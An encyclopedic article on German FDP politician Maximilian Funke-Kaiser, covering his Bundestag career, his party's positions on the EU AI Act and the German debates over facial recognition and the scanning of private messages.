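# Maximilian Funke-Kaiser: political career and work on digital policy

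## Career from Augsburg to the Bundestag, 2021 to 2025

Maximilian Funke-Kaiser (born 17 August 1993 in Augsburg) is a German politician of the Free Democratic Party (FDP), the country's liberal, pro-market party. He sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, from 2021 to 2025 and was the FDP parliamentary group's spokesperson on digital policy. The FDP was part of the federal government for most of that time, during which the European Union negotiated and passed the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. Funke-Kaiser held no ministry, but his record is of interest mainly because he spoke on digital matters for a governing party while Germany was deciding what it wanted from the law.

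### Education and the 2021 election

His full surname is Funke genannt Kaiser ("Funke, called Kaiser"), and he registered under it as a candidate in 2025. He graduated from the University of Augsburg, according to Wikipedia's *Maximilian Funke-Kaiser*. OpenSanctions, a database of people in public office, gives his education as *Betriebswirt*, a qualification in business administration. That entry may be unreliable, because OpenSanctions bases its profile of him largely on Wikidata, which volunteers and automated tools edit. On the official candidate list for 2025, he gave his profession only as member of the Bundestag, so the list doesn't clarify his qualification. Several of his Bavarian colleagues also listed a trade, such as lawyer, interpreter or professor of medicine.

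He entered parliament at the election of 26 September 2021, aged 28, through his party's list in Bavaria. German voters cast one vote for a constituency candidate and a second for a party. The second vote determines each party's share of the seats. A party's constituency winners take their seats first, and the remaining seats go, in order, to candidates on the ranked lists it draws up in each federal state.

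In 2021 the FDP took 11.5 percent of the second votes and 92 seats without winning a constituency, so all of its members entered the Bundestag through party lists. Party delegates vote on the ranking of candidates before the election, which gives these members reason to care about their standing within the party as well as about the voters at home. Specialist work in a field such as digital policy is one way to earn that standing, though rankings also reflect regional balance and personal alliances.

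### Spokesperson and committee member

A parliamentary group (*Fraktion*) is the organised body of one party's members in the Bundestag. It has a spokesperson for each subject, who follows the legislation, prepares the group's position, often speaks on it in the chamber and answers journalists. Spokespersons have no executive power and cannot instruct a ministry, and the group as a whole decides how to vote. In a governing party the job is slightly awkward, because the spokesperson has to defend the government's compromises while still pressing for what the party originally wanted.

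Funke-Kaiser was a full member of the Digital Committee (*Ausschuss für Digitales*). The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 43. Sitzung* (2023), the verbatim minutes of the committee's meeting on 20 September 2023, lists him, Maximilian Mordhorst, Volker Redder and Frank Schäffler as the FDP's four full members. The Social Democrats (SPD) had ten, the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) nine, the Greens five, the right-wing AfD four and the Left two. One further member belonged to no group. The three governing parties held 19 of the 34 seats belonging to groups, enough to carry any vote on which they agreed. The SPD and the Greens had only 15 between them, so the coalition needed the FDP's votes for its majority.

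The committee set two rounds of five minutes for each group, whatever its size, to question the day's main guest, Claudia Plattner, the new head of the federal cybersecurity agency BSI. Four FDP members therefore shared as much time as ten Social Democrats. Outside experts were also divided roughly equally. For a hearing on international digital policy planned for October 2023, the committee allowed up to nine experts, two each for the two largest groups and one each for the other groups and the chair. A small group with a well-prepared spokesperson could therefore be heard more often than its share of the vote would suggest.

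Small groups also had trouble covering two meetings at once. Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left had to be in the plenary chamber for a digital policy debate at about the time the committee was due to discuss the digital ministry's budget. She asked to take both of her speaking turns together and early in the committee's discussion. Jens Zimmermann of the SPD objected that the smallest group could not open the discussion with double time, and the chair, Tabea Rößner of the Greens, decided to let her join by video. The FDP had more people to send, with four full members and four deputies.

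A committee's power over a text depends on its role. When it has the lead (*federführend*), it prepares the recommendation on which the full Bundestag votes. On that September day, the committee had the lead on an AfD motion about broadband. For other items, such as the 2024 budget, it only advises the lead committee, in that case the Budget Committee. It can also take up a subject on its own initiative, as it did with Plattner's visit and a report on mobile coverage. It then chiefly scrutinises ministries and agencies, since there is no text to amend.

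The Bundestag's *Protokoll der 49. Sitzung* (2023) lists a government report on the AI Safety Summit on the agenda for 15 November, followed by a CDU/CSU motion on the European AI law. Britain had hosted the summit at the start of the month, and Funke-Kaiser had spoken on the law in the plenary in October. Minutes from the Bundestag (2023) show that he was still one of the FDP's four full members on 13 December, a few days after negotiators in Brussels had reached agreement on the law.

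His public profile was broader than AI. Of the twenty articles on the first page of his tag at netzpolitik.org, a German digital rights news site, nine concern an EU proposal to scan private messages for child abuse material, which critics call chat control. Two cover biometric surveillance under the AI Act. Most of the rest deal with internet access, fibre networks, network fees, data centres and digital identity. Someone who followed him only through the site would have seen him much more often as an opponent of message scanning than as a voice on AI regulation. The selection reflects the site's civil liberties campaigning, and a trade paper for software companies would probably have covered a different mix of topics.

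### The coalition's digital programme

The FDP had worked out much of its digital policy before Funke-Kaiser entered the Bundestag. The FDP-Fraktion's *10 Weichenstellungen für die Digitale Erneuerung Deutschlands* (2021), a January resolution from the party's time in opposition, accused Angela Merkel's government of having no sense of direction on digital change. It argued that the pandemic had exposed how far Germany's digital infrastructure lagged, and that the government kept creating new bodies to cover for the lack of a plan.

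In December 2021 the FDP formed a government with the SPD and the Greens under Chancellor Olaf Scholz. It was known as the traffic-light coalition because the parties' colours are red, yellow and green. Their coalition agreement contained several commitments that a liberal digital politician could welcome. According to the articles under *Schlagwort*, the partners promised a right to encryption, rejected the scanning of private communication and undertook to regulate biometric surveillance more strictly at national level. They also promised a transparency law under which the state would publish expert reports and official data without waiting for requests.

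The division of ministries made these promises harder to keep. Volker Wissing of the FDP ran the Ministry for Digital and Transport, and his party colleague Marco Buschmann ran Justice. The Interior Ministry, which is responsible for the police and led Germany's side in the talks on message scanning, went to Nancy Faeser of the SPD. An encryption bill from Wissing's ministry therefore needed the consent of the Interior Ministry, which had quite different priorities and, netzpolitik.org reported, blocked the bill. Funke-Kaiser's group complained about this but could not overrule a minister from another party without risking the coalition.

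### The AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, five months before Funke-Kaiser won his seat. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on its content in December 2023. The law, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages after that date.

The basic idea is to grade duties by risk, and the risk depends mostly on what a system is for:

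- **Banned practices.** The law prohibits a short list of uses outright, among them social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. The police may use live facial recognition in public spaces only under narrow exceptions.
- **High-risk systems.** These are systems for sensitive purposes that the law lists, such as selecting job applicants, judging creditworthiness or deciding on access to public benefits, and also AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible.
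- **Transparency duties.** People should know when they are dealing with a chatbot, and providers and users of certain systems must mark or disclose artificial content.
- **Everything else.** Most other software that uses AI, such as spam filters, carries few or no new duties under the law.

General-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks, fit this scheme badly because their risk can't be judged from a single purpose. The Commission's original proposal had no separate rules for them. Parliament and the member states added these rules during the negotiations, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks.

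As a member of the Bundestag, Funke-Kaiser had no vote on the AI Act, an EU regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, adopted it. The Bundestag could influence Germany's position in the Council through ordinary pressure on ministers and through Article 23 of the German constitution, which lets it adopt an opinion that the government must take into account in the negotiations. Governing groups have the votes to pass such an opinion but do so sparingly, because it amounts to correcting their own ministers in public. National parliaments regain some influence after adoption, because each country must name the authorities that enforce the law and may set stricter rules than the EU minimum on a few questions, such as biometric surveillance. Funke-Kaiser could therefore argue for a German position and work on how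 Germany would apply the act.

### The end of the mandate

The coalition collapsed on 6 November 2024, when Scholz dismissed the FDP's leader, Finance Minister Christian Lindner, after a long dispute over the budget and economic policy. Buschmann also left the government. Wissing left the FDP and stayed on as minister, so the party lost the digital ministry. Funke-Kaiser went from the governing side to the opposition within a day. Unfinished projects, including the right to encryption and the transparency law, had little chance of passing because the Bundestag does not carry bills over from one parliament to the next.

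Funke-Kaiser stood again in the early election of 23 February 2025. According to the federal returning officer's *Lists for individual Länder of parties*, he was eighth on the FDP's Bavarian list and the party's candidate in the constituency of Augsburg-Stadt. Seven candidates listed as sitting members of the Bundestag ranked below him, including Lukas Köhler in 16th place.

His opponents in Augsburg included Volker Ullrich of the CSU and Claudia Roth of the Greens, then minister of state for culture. He was never likely to return to the Bundestag by winning the constituency. Ullrich came first but did not get a seat, because a 2023 electoral reform had fixed the size of the Bundestag at 630 and gave constituency winners seats only if their party's share of second votes covered them.

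Everything therefore depended on the FDP's national result, which was only 4.3 percent according to the party's own report on its work, *Geschäftsbericht der Freien Demokraten 2023* (2025). A party needs five percent of the second votes or victories in three constituencies to take part in the distribution of seats. According to KGParl (2018), the research commission on the history of German parliamentarism, one constituency was enough at first, and the number rose to three before the 1957 election. The FDP had won no constituencies even in 2021, a good year for the party, and could not hope to win three in 2025.

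The FDP missed the five percent threshold by about a third of a million votes nationwide. Those votes would have returned the party to the Bundestag, but probably not Funke-Kaiser. With exactly five percent, the FDP would have won around 35 of the 630 seats. Bavaria, which has about a sixth of the German electorate, would have supplied five or six of them, too few to reach his eighth place on the list.

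Explanations of the defeat differ, at least in emphasis. In the party's report, its federal managing director, Maria Wandel, called the result bitter but defended the decision to seek new elections, arguing that the FDP could not have got its economic policy past the SPD and the Greens. *Die Welt*'s Thorsten Jungholt, whose commentary appears in the party-friendly press review *Der Bundestag wird ärmer* (2025), put more weight on the party's performance, saying that FDP voters judge it by what it delivers in office and had been deeply unhappy with the coalition. Digital policy hardly figures in either account.

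Funke-Kaiser kept his seat for several weeks after the election, because a Bundestag stays in office until the next one convenes. The new parliament first met on 25 March 2025, the last possible date, according to Wikipedia's *21st Bundestag*. In the weeks before that, the old Bundestag amended the constitution to allow far more borrowing. The FDP group voted against the change, one of its last acts before its members gave up their seats.

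## The FDP's case on the EU AI Act and his part in it

The FDP group set out its position on the AI Act in January 2023. The member states had agreed on a common text in the Council on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament was still working on its own version. Germany had supported the Council's text but attached a statement pointing to room for improvement, which the government described as part of its negotiating position in an answer printed the following August (Bundestag, 2023). The governing parties could therefore still argue about what Germany should ask for, and they did so separately. The SPD announced twelve points of its own on 18 January in a press release, the SPD-Fraktion's *KI-Verordnung* (2023), which put fundamental rights first and innovation second.

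The FDP-Fraktion (2023) published its recommendations as a three-page position paper without a named author. The imprint lists only Johannes Vogel, as the person responsible under press law. Funke-Kaiser may well have worked on the paper as digital policy spokesperson, but it is evidence of what the group wanted. He made his own arguments in parliament later that year.

The group argued that German companies were falling behind in AI. It cited a 2022 survey by the industry association Bitkom, in which only 5 percent of companies with fewer than 100 employees used AI, and an expert estimate that AI could raise German economic output by more than 11 percent within the decade. It still welcomed a single European law, because common rules could give developers and users legal certainty. Five of its six demands were meant to keep the law light, while the other, a ban on facial recognition in public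 places and on social scoring by the state, would have made it stricter.

### The demands of January 2023

The group wanted a narrow definition of AI, close to the one used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. It wanted the law to cover only systems that carry risks specific to AI and that rely on machine learning or on knowledge-based methods, in which a program draws conclusions from facts and rules written by people. It argued that a vague definition could cover ordinary software and greatly damage the IT industry. The CDU/CSU-Fraktion went further that July. Its motion, *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), put machine learning at the core of the definition and objected even to including knowledge-based methods, because they might extend the definition to conventional programs.

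One difficulty is that harm doesn't depend much on the technique. In the Bundestag debate of 13 October 2023 (*Stenografischer Bericht, 129. Sitzung*, 2023), Tabea Rößner of the Greens recalled the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which AI had led to false fraud accusations against tens of thousands of families. She was defending the rules for high-risk systems, but her example also bears on the definition, because a family that loses its benefits is harmed much the same whether or not the faulty program used machine learning. The final Act came close to what the FDP wanted. It covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, but the Act still covers knowledge-based systems.

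High-risk status brings many duties, so the FDP also wanted the Commission to be able to take systems off the list if they turned out not to endanger fundamental rights. The original proposal allowed the Commission only to add uses. Under the final Act it can also remove them, provided that this does not lower the overall level of protection. The Act also exempts listed systems that only perform narrow or preparatory tasks. This exemption probably matters more in practice, because providers can apply it themselves without waiting for the Commission. In October, Petra Sitte of the Left objected that the big technology companies would in effect assess their own risk, and that the draft left them loopholes for restricting fundamental rights.

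For start-ups, the FDP-Fraktion focused on the conformity assessment, in which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements. It wanted companies to carry out the assessment themselves in most cases, following clear checklists, because new outside testing bodies would add cost and delay. It also asked the Commission for practical guides well before the rules applied, since most start-ups have no legal department and the rules are hard to follow without one.

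The Left, by contrast, called for a supervisory authority that would check high-risk systems before they reached the market, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023). Such a check takes time, but without it an authority may learn of a discriminatory hiring program only after the program has turned people away. The final Act lets providers assess most of the listed uses themselves, although some biometric systems need an outside body and products such as medical devices follow their existing procedures. The Commission had already proposed this arrangement in 2021, so the FDP can't take much credit for it. However, the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

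Hardly anyone opposed regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under an authority's supervision. The FDP wanted authorities to apply data protection law and the AI Act more flexibly there, and to document what they learned so that lawmakers could use it in later revisions. Armand Zorn of the SPD made a similar case in October, and Funke-Kaiser applauded. The Act obliges every member state to set up at least one sandbox, but it gives companies less freedom than the FDP had hoped for. Companies that follow the agreed plan in good faith are not fined, but they remain liable for damage to others. Data protection law still applies, apart from a limited permission to reuse personal data for projects in the public interest.

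The group's demand on general-purpose AI mattered most later on. It argued that developers cannot foresee every use of such systems, so the law should require only what they can realistically deliver on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also wanted them to share information about this with the companies that put products based on their systems on the market. Developers of free and open-source AI, in its view, should be responsible for their own part, not for the duties of whoever sells the finished product.

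This moderate position fitted the group's concern for start-ups. A small company that builds on someone else's model can't document how that model works unless the model's maker passes the information on. Sitte made a related point from the left in October, warning that schools, public authorities, small companies and non-profit groups would carry heavier burdens than the corporations whose models they used. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023) shows that Franziska Brantner, the Green state secretary at the economics ministry, also defended transparency duties for the sake of smaller companies when she reported on the finished deal in December.

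The final Act requires model makers to give this information to companies further down the supply chain. It exempts open-source models from most of the documentation requirements, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risks. On open source, the FDP group got more of what it wanted than the government it supported did. When Barbara Benkstein of the AfD asked about the exemption in December, Brantner replied that the government was critical of it.

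### The debate of 13 October 2023

Both motions before the Bundestag that day came from the opposition. The CDU/CSU was worried that 73 percent of foundation models (or base models, the large models on which other applications run) came from the United States and another 15 percent from China. These terms overlap with what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. The CDU/CSU wanted documentation duties only for very large developers of such models. It also wanted to remove a separate fundamental-rights assessment that the European Parliament had added, because it said the law already protected these rights sufficiently.

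In its motion, the AfD warned of overregulation and prohibitive costs for small companies, according to the Bundestag's summary, *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023). The party also wanted to keep AI legal for border protection and checking travel documents, and to extend the ban on social scoring to private companies. Tobias Bacherle of the Greens said the AfD had copied half of its text from the European Parliament and submitted it too late to make a difference.

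Funke-Kaiser spent about half of his speech on the CDU/CSU's record. He agreed that generative AI held the greatest potential for innovation, but said the CDU/CSU had recognised this too late. In 2018 OpenAI had presented GPT-1, a language model with 117 million parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. That same year the government, then led by the CDU/CSU, had published an AI strategy that did not mention generative AI. By the time the government updated the strategy in 2020, OpenAI had reached 175 billion parameters with GPT-3, but the update did not mention generative AI either. He said generative AI had caught the CDU/CSU unprepared, and that its original mistake was failing to make a German and European model a clear goal in 2018.

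This is a fair criticism of the old strategy, though it relies heavily on hindsight. He said GPT-1 could hold human-like conversations, which overstates what it could do. It was a research model for language tasks, and few people outside the field noticed it. He also insisted that the technology had not surprised the FDP, but named nothing his party had proposed on generative AI before ChatGPT. Ronja Kemmer of the CDU kept interrupting him on this point to ask where the FDP's motions had been.

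His argument about who gains from strict rules was stronger. He said he was alarmed when the heads of technology companies that worked almost unregulated in the United States called for the toughest possible regulation in Europe. He argued that bureaucracy was a negligible expense for them but hurt small AI companies most, so overregulation protected the position of Microsoft and Google. He wanted an *Ermöglichungsverordnung*, a law that makes AI possible, and asked for pragmatic rules for base models that developers could easily follow.

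Compliance has fixed costs that large companies can spread more easily, but a law can set thresholds that spare small developers, as the CDU/CSU proposed for foundation models and as the final Act does for the duties on systemic risk. The Greens also disputed the idea that rules mainly hold companies back. Rößner argued that common standards created legal certainty and fair competition, and that many companies were asking for them. In committee a few weeks later, she added that only about 15 percent of companies used AI and that more would probably do so if the rules were clear. The FDP had made much the same argument for legal certainty in its own paper, and the two parties differed more over how much law that required.

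Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU replied that Funke-Kaiser was still going over 2018 after two years in government. He said the old strategy had deliberately not described every technology and had been open to all of them. He also said that a figure in the speech, 1.6 billion euros of AI investment during the parliamentary term, was simply invented. Citing the government's answers to parliamentary questions, he said it was cutting its AI funds by more than 20 percent. Funke-Kaiser interjected that the CDU/CSU couldn't do sums, but gave no breakdown of the 1.6 billion.

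Funke-Kaiser later asked Reinhard Brandl of the CSU, who had complained about the law under negotiation in Brussels, whether he had spoken to Ursula von der Leyen. As Commission president, she was responsible for the draft, and she came from Brandl's own political camp. Brandl said he was in close contact with colleagues in the European Parliament, who agreed with him but had to compromise. Funke-Kaiser's question made a good debating point, but the same point could also be made about the FDP in Berlin.

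Earlier in the debate, Nadine Schön of the CDU had picked up on an inconsistency in the coalition's position. Michael Theurer, the FDP state secretary at the digital ministry, had said that points from the CDU/CSU motion guided the government's negotiations, but the SPD and Green speakers before him had attacked that motion. When Schön asked who was negotiating for Germany, Funke-Kaiser shouted that it was obviously the digital ministry. Kemmer shouted back that the economics ministry saw this differently. Both claims had some basis, since the CDU/CSU motion cites a government answer saying that the justice and economics ministries shared the formal lead and the digital ministry was to conduct the talks.

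By then the government had a common position on base models. Theurer called for self-regulation only, and Brantner spoke of binding self-regulation for development, with legal rules for applications according to their risk. This was already less strict than the FDP's January paper, in which the group had accepted requirements for the original providers.

Speakers mentioned more drastic dangers only in passing. Theurer cited Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could mean the end of humanity, but said that one need not go that far. Parsa Marvi of the SPD described demands for a moratorium on AI development as questionable. In his speech, Funke-Kaiser did not mention a loss of human control over advanced AI or the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems.

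### The Digital Committee in late 2023

On 8 November, the Digital Committee considered a motion by The Left to class all foundation models as high-risk. Funke-Kaiser called it the epitome of hostility to technology. He said Europe would no longer be able to develop such models and the work would move elsewhere. He offered no evidence for this prediction, but few colleagues wanted the blanket rule either. Kemmer objected that the risk depended on the application, and Rößner wanted a more flexible solution.

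Funke-Kaiser told the committee that it was important to get the AI Act and to address the risks. He thanked the economics ministry's representative, Anna Christmann of the Greens, for opposing overregulation of foundation models. But he considered the really important step to be the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, had just agreed. Such a code can reach American and Japanese companies that a purely German rule would miss, but it is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no fine.

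That month the FDP-Fraktion (2023) published a second, much longer paper, on the opportunities of AI. It covers transport, health, schools, farming and other fields, with proposals including a chief technology officer in every educational institution. The boldest proposals concern public administration. An AI platform would check applications for family benefits, and at first an official would approve each decision. Once the platform worked almost without error, decisions would no longer need an official's approval, but citizens could object afterwards and have a person review the case.

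The AI Act classes decisions on public benefits as a high-risk use. The group was therefore promoting a use for which its own government was helping to negotiate some of the strictest rules, a month after Rößner had raised the Dutch scandal. The paper includes safeguards elsewhere, such as traceable criteria in job placement and a legal basis for controlling the tax authorities' algorithms. The family benefits plan relies more on people noticing and contesting wrong decisions, which families in difficulty may find hard.

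On 13 December, five days after the deal in Brussels, two ministries reported on the result to the committee. Maximilian Mordhorst spoke for the FDP in the first round and asked about surveillance and emotion recognition. Brantner was fairly satisfied. She said makers of models without systemic risk would mostly work with codes of practice, as Germany, France and Italy had proposed. Jarzombek objected that the deal permitted biometric surveillance while burying foundation models in bureaucracy.

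Funke-Kaiser joined by video for a separate session with Wissing, the digital minister. He treated the Act as a source of legal certainty and asked what else small and medium-sized companies needed to use AI. Citing figures he attributed to the economic research institute DIW, he said output would grow by 330 billion euros if half of all German companies used AI. Wissing declined to judge the deal before he had seen the text. He repeated that the law should regulate applications, not the technology, and pointed to *Mission KI*, a ministry project for a voluntary quality label. Germany announced its approval only shortly before the member states voted on 2 February 2024, and the SPD parliamentary group welcomed the decision with relief in *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act* (2024).

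### The harder line of 2025 and the delay of 2026

The FDP's tone had changed by the February 2025 election campaign. Christian Dürr, the leader of its parliamentary group, demanded that the EU rework the Act and exempt base models from it. In his own post that day, Funke-Kaiser complained that the televised election debate had ignored digitalisation.

The biggest change since January 2023 concerned the makers of large models. The group had then wanted realistic duties for them, whereas Dürr now wanted none under the Act. Theurer's call for self-regulation in October 2023 falls between these positions, so the shift had begun while the FDP was still in government. Leaving the coalition probably made it easier to state the new position openly, since the party no longer had to defend a compromise that its own ministers had helped to approve. But the exemption is hard to reconcile with the group's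 earlier case for start-ups, because small companies that build on large models have a harder time meeting their own duties if the makers don't have to provide any information.

The EU has since given companies more time without granting that exemption. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU delayed them partly because technical standards and guidelines were not ready. In 2023 the FDP had asked for such guides ahead of the deadline rather than for a later deadline.

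Germany's law implementing the AI Act dates from June 2026, about ten months after the deadline for member states to name their supervisory authorities. The government's draft gave the central role to the Federal Network Agency, which already oversees telecoms and energy networks, and tasked it with setting up a sandbox. In 2023, parties from the CDU/CSU to the Greens had warned against scattering supervision across many authorities, as had happened with data protection. By June 2026 the FDP had been out of the Bundestag for more than a year, so it had no vote on the law.

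## Facial recognition and the scanning of private messages

The FDP wanted the AI Act to be less strict for companies and stricter for the police, with a ban on facial recognition in public places. The party fought even harder against chat control, the EU proposal to search private messages for child abuse material. Funke-Kaiser's own role is clearest on this issue, because he helped start an open letter against the proposal in 2024.

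### Live identification under the AI Act

The AI Act treats facial recognition as one form of remote biometric identification. The Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works explains in *Keine Echtzeit-Überwachung durch KI im öffentlichen Raum* that such a system identifies people without their active involvement, usually from a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. It can use a person's gait as well as their face. Facial recognition software turns each face the camera picks up into a set of numbers and looks for similar sets in a file of wanted people. Unlocking a phone by face is different because the owner takes part and the phone checks for only one face.

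The Act forbids the police to use live facial recognition in public spaces, except to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to locate or identify suspects in certain serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In urgent cases the police may start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours.

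The police can use these exceptions only if live identification is authorised in national law, which may allow less than the Act does or nothing at all. The Act classes searches of recorded footage as high-risk and allows them under looser conditions. The police need approval for these searches, except for the first identification of a suspect, and member states may again set stricter rules.

The Left criticised both sets of rules in a March 2024 motion, *Anonymität erhalten* (Domscheit-Berg, Sitte and colleagues, 2024). Its stronger objection was that the Act does not define when live identification becomes retrospective, so the police could film a demonstration, wait a short while and then search the footage under the looser rules. It also objected that mere suspicion of a crime was enough for a live search, which leaves out the Act's restriction to serious offences.

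### The coalition's promise of a ban

The 2021 coalition agreement set out stricter limits than the Act contains. The parties wanted European law to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces, rejected biometric surveillance and promised to guarantee a right to anonymity in public and online. But when the member states negotiated the Act, the German government supported exceptions and left open the option of retrospective identification. Basic Thinking (2023), a German technology blog, described this as a breach of the agreement. The FDP group's January 2023 demand for a ban was therefore also directed at its own government.

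After the EU settled on exceptions, campaigners turned to national law. On 13 March 2024, seventeen organisations signed an open letter, AlgorithmWatch's *Menschenrechte schützen* (2024), arguing that the coalition could still keep its promise by banning every form of remote biometric identification in Germany. The signatories included Amnesty International, the Chaos Computer Club and LOAD, an association for liberal internet policy.

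Members of the governing parties had already told netzpolitik.org that they wanted stricter German rules, including a ban on live facial and emotion recognition. An SPD interior politician then asked to keep the exceptions, citing the increased threat to security. The site asked the coalition's members again and reported that they still wanted the ban. Funke-Kaiser's group had held that position since January 2023, and the site lists both articles under his name.

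The SPD politician had a serious point. The exceptions cover situations such as a kidnapping or an expected attack, when few people would want the police to go without a tool that works. A total ban would also leave no uses to approve, so the Act's safeguards for each use would no longer apply.

One argument against facial recognition is that a camera looking for one person has to scan everyone who walks past. If 100,000 people pass through a station in a day and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, officers have a hundred false alarms to check, even if no wanted person was there. In a later motion, *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme*, Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues (2026) from the Left cite a 2017 trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station as an example of this problem. They add that the software recognises women and people with dark skin less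 reliably, so these groups would face more of the false alarms.

The ban found support at a 2024 Bundestag hearing on data protection law. Eike Richter, a constitutional lawyer at Hamburg's police academy, saw no constitutional objection to it and thought lawmakers might even be obliged to pass one, according to *Data protection amendment*, a report by the German technology news site heise online. He said German police already needed explicit permission for such systems, but that this requirement appeared to have little effect. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club gave an example from Saxony, where a covert system called PerIS became widely known only after a parliamentary inquiry. The coalition never put the ban into law, and the data protection bill lapsed when the parliament ended early.

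### The security package of autumn 2024

In August 2024 a man killed three people with a knife at a festival in Solingen. The government responded with a security package that covered asylum and weapons law and let investigators compare a suspect's photo with pictures on the internet. A draft bill from Interior Minister Nancy Faeser, which became public that August, included the same idea. According to Biometric Update's *Draft bill allowing German police to search web with facial recognition panned*, it would have let police match stills from violent videos with social media posts to identify or find suspects.

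The coalition groups narrowed the proposal in October. As heise online's *Security package* reported, they excluded victims and witnesses from the searches and let the authorities work only with providers based in the EU or the Schengen area. They limited the automated analysis of police databases, another new power, to the most serious crimes, such as murder and forming a terrorist organisation. The government also had to set out the lawful use of the powers in a separate regulation and involve the federal data protection commissioner.

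Konstantin Kuhle, who negotiated for the FDP, called the result a moderate expansion of police powers that respected fundamental rights. The deal is evidence of what the FDP group would accept, but only weak evidence of Funke-Kaiser's own view. It did not formally conflict with the ban the group had asked for, because it covered pictures on the internet, not live recognition in public places. In practice the two overlap, since someone photographed at a demonstration becomes searchable as soon as a stranger posts the picture. Civil rights groups had made a broader case against the package in Digitale Gesellschaft's *Haltung zeigen* (2024), an open letter that accused the coalition of rushing in mass biometric surveillance despite open questions about its effectiveness and legality.

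There was also a technical problem, which the Bundestag's research service later examined in *Biometrischer Abgleich mit Bildern aus dem Internet* (2026). Comparing two photos is easy, but finding one face among billions of pictures requires someone to have collected and indexed those pictures first. A search that started from scratch each time would have to download images, convert the faces into numbers, compare them and delete them. This could take months or years, by which time much of the internet would have changed. Restricting the search to a few sites doesn't help much, since a single large platform may hold billions of images. Three outside experts agreed that such a search isn't practical without stored data.

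The AI Act, however, prohibits using AI to build facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of the internet. The search would therefore be lawful only if it fell within a gap in that ban. Vogtschmidt and colleagues list several gaps that the research service had identified, including databases built for a targeted investigation, databases built without AI, and measures for national security.

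The Bundestag passed the package on 18 October 2024, but the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, blocked the part with the new search powers the same day. Conservative-led states objected mainly that the powers did not go far enough, so the liberals' reservations had little effect on the outcome. The coalition broke up less than three weeks later.

Germany has since moved away from the ban. Police in Frankfurt have used live facial recognition around the main station since the summer of 2025, the first regular use in the country. The CDU/CSU and SPD government that took office that year revived the internet searches. At a Bundestag hearing in September 2026, experts called its bills unconstitutional (Koever 2026, *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*).

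The Federal Police, who are responsible for railway stations, are also to get live facial recognition. The Bundestag first voted in July 2026 to allow it in particular situations of danger, according to taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026). The bill needed a majority of all members, not just of those voting, and got it only when the Bundestag repeated the vote on 25 September, according to ntv's *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse* (2026). The Bundesrat also approved the bill.

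### How message scanning works

The European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse in May 2022. It would have let authorities order services to search for abuse images known to investigators, for new images, and for grooming, in which an adult tries to win a child's trust in order to abuse them.

A service that can read its users' messages can search them on its own servers. End-to-end encryption prevents this because only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys. The search then has to take place on the phone itself, before the app encrypts a message or after it decrypts one, which is called client-side scanning. To find known images, the app calculates a digital fingerprint of each picture, compares it with a list of fingerprints and reports any match. New images and grooming are harder to detect because software has to classify what a picture shows or what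 a conversation means, and it will sometimes wrongly flag a family photo or a clumsy joke as a crime.

People encrypt messages so that nobody else learns what is in them, and scanning defeats that purpose whenever it reports something. Supporters can still say that scanning doesn't break encryption, because the encryption stays intact. Whoever controls the list of fingerprints could also add other material without changing the app, and users would have no easy way of noticing. In 2021, a group of cryptographers and security researchers concluded that client-side scanning amounts to mass interception spread across everyone's devices, according to *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026) on the privacy site anoni.net.

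### The dispute with Nancy Faeser

The coalition agreement rejected the scanning of private communication, but the parties disagreed about what this implied. Faeser spoke of moving closer to the Commission's plan. The two FDP-led ministries, Justice and Digital, refused to accept client-side scanning and wanted to exempt email and messenger services entirely, according to the article *Coalition agreement “interpreted differently” by SPD and FDP*. The Interior Ministry made some concessions on encrypted messages but still wanted services to scan unencrypted chats and emails, which the FDP and the Greens dismissed as a light version of chat control.

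In 2022 the FDP and the Greens drafted a formal Bundestag position under Article 23 of the constitution, which the government would have had to take into account in the EU talks. netzpolitik.org published the draft in an article it also lists under Funke-Kaiser's name. The plan was bold for two governing parties, but they had no majority without Faeser's SPD. When the Left put its own motion against the scanning plans to a vote, the coalition groups rejected it, although SPD interior politicians spoke against client-side scanning in the same debate.

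The Digital Committee took up the subject on 1 March 2023. Five weeks later the federal government settled on a common position. It welcomed the Commission's draft as a joint European approach with a clear and lasting legal basis (Bundesregierung, 2023). It did not rule out all scanning of private communication, and the Chaos Computer Club accused it of breaking the coalition agreement. Justice Minister Marco Buschmann carried on separately. He and the justice ministers of Austria, Luxembourg, Liechtenstein and Switzerland wrote to their EU colleagues, urging them to join the debate even though interior ministries were running the negotiations.

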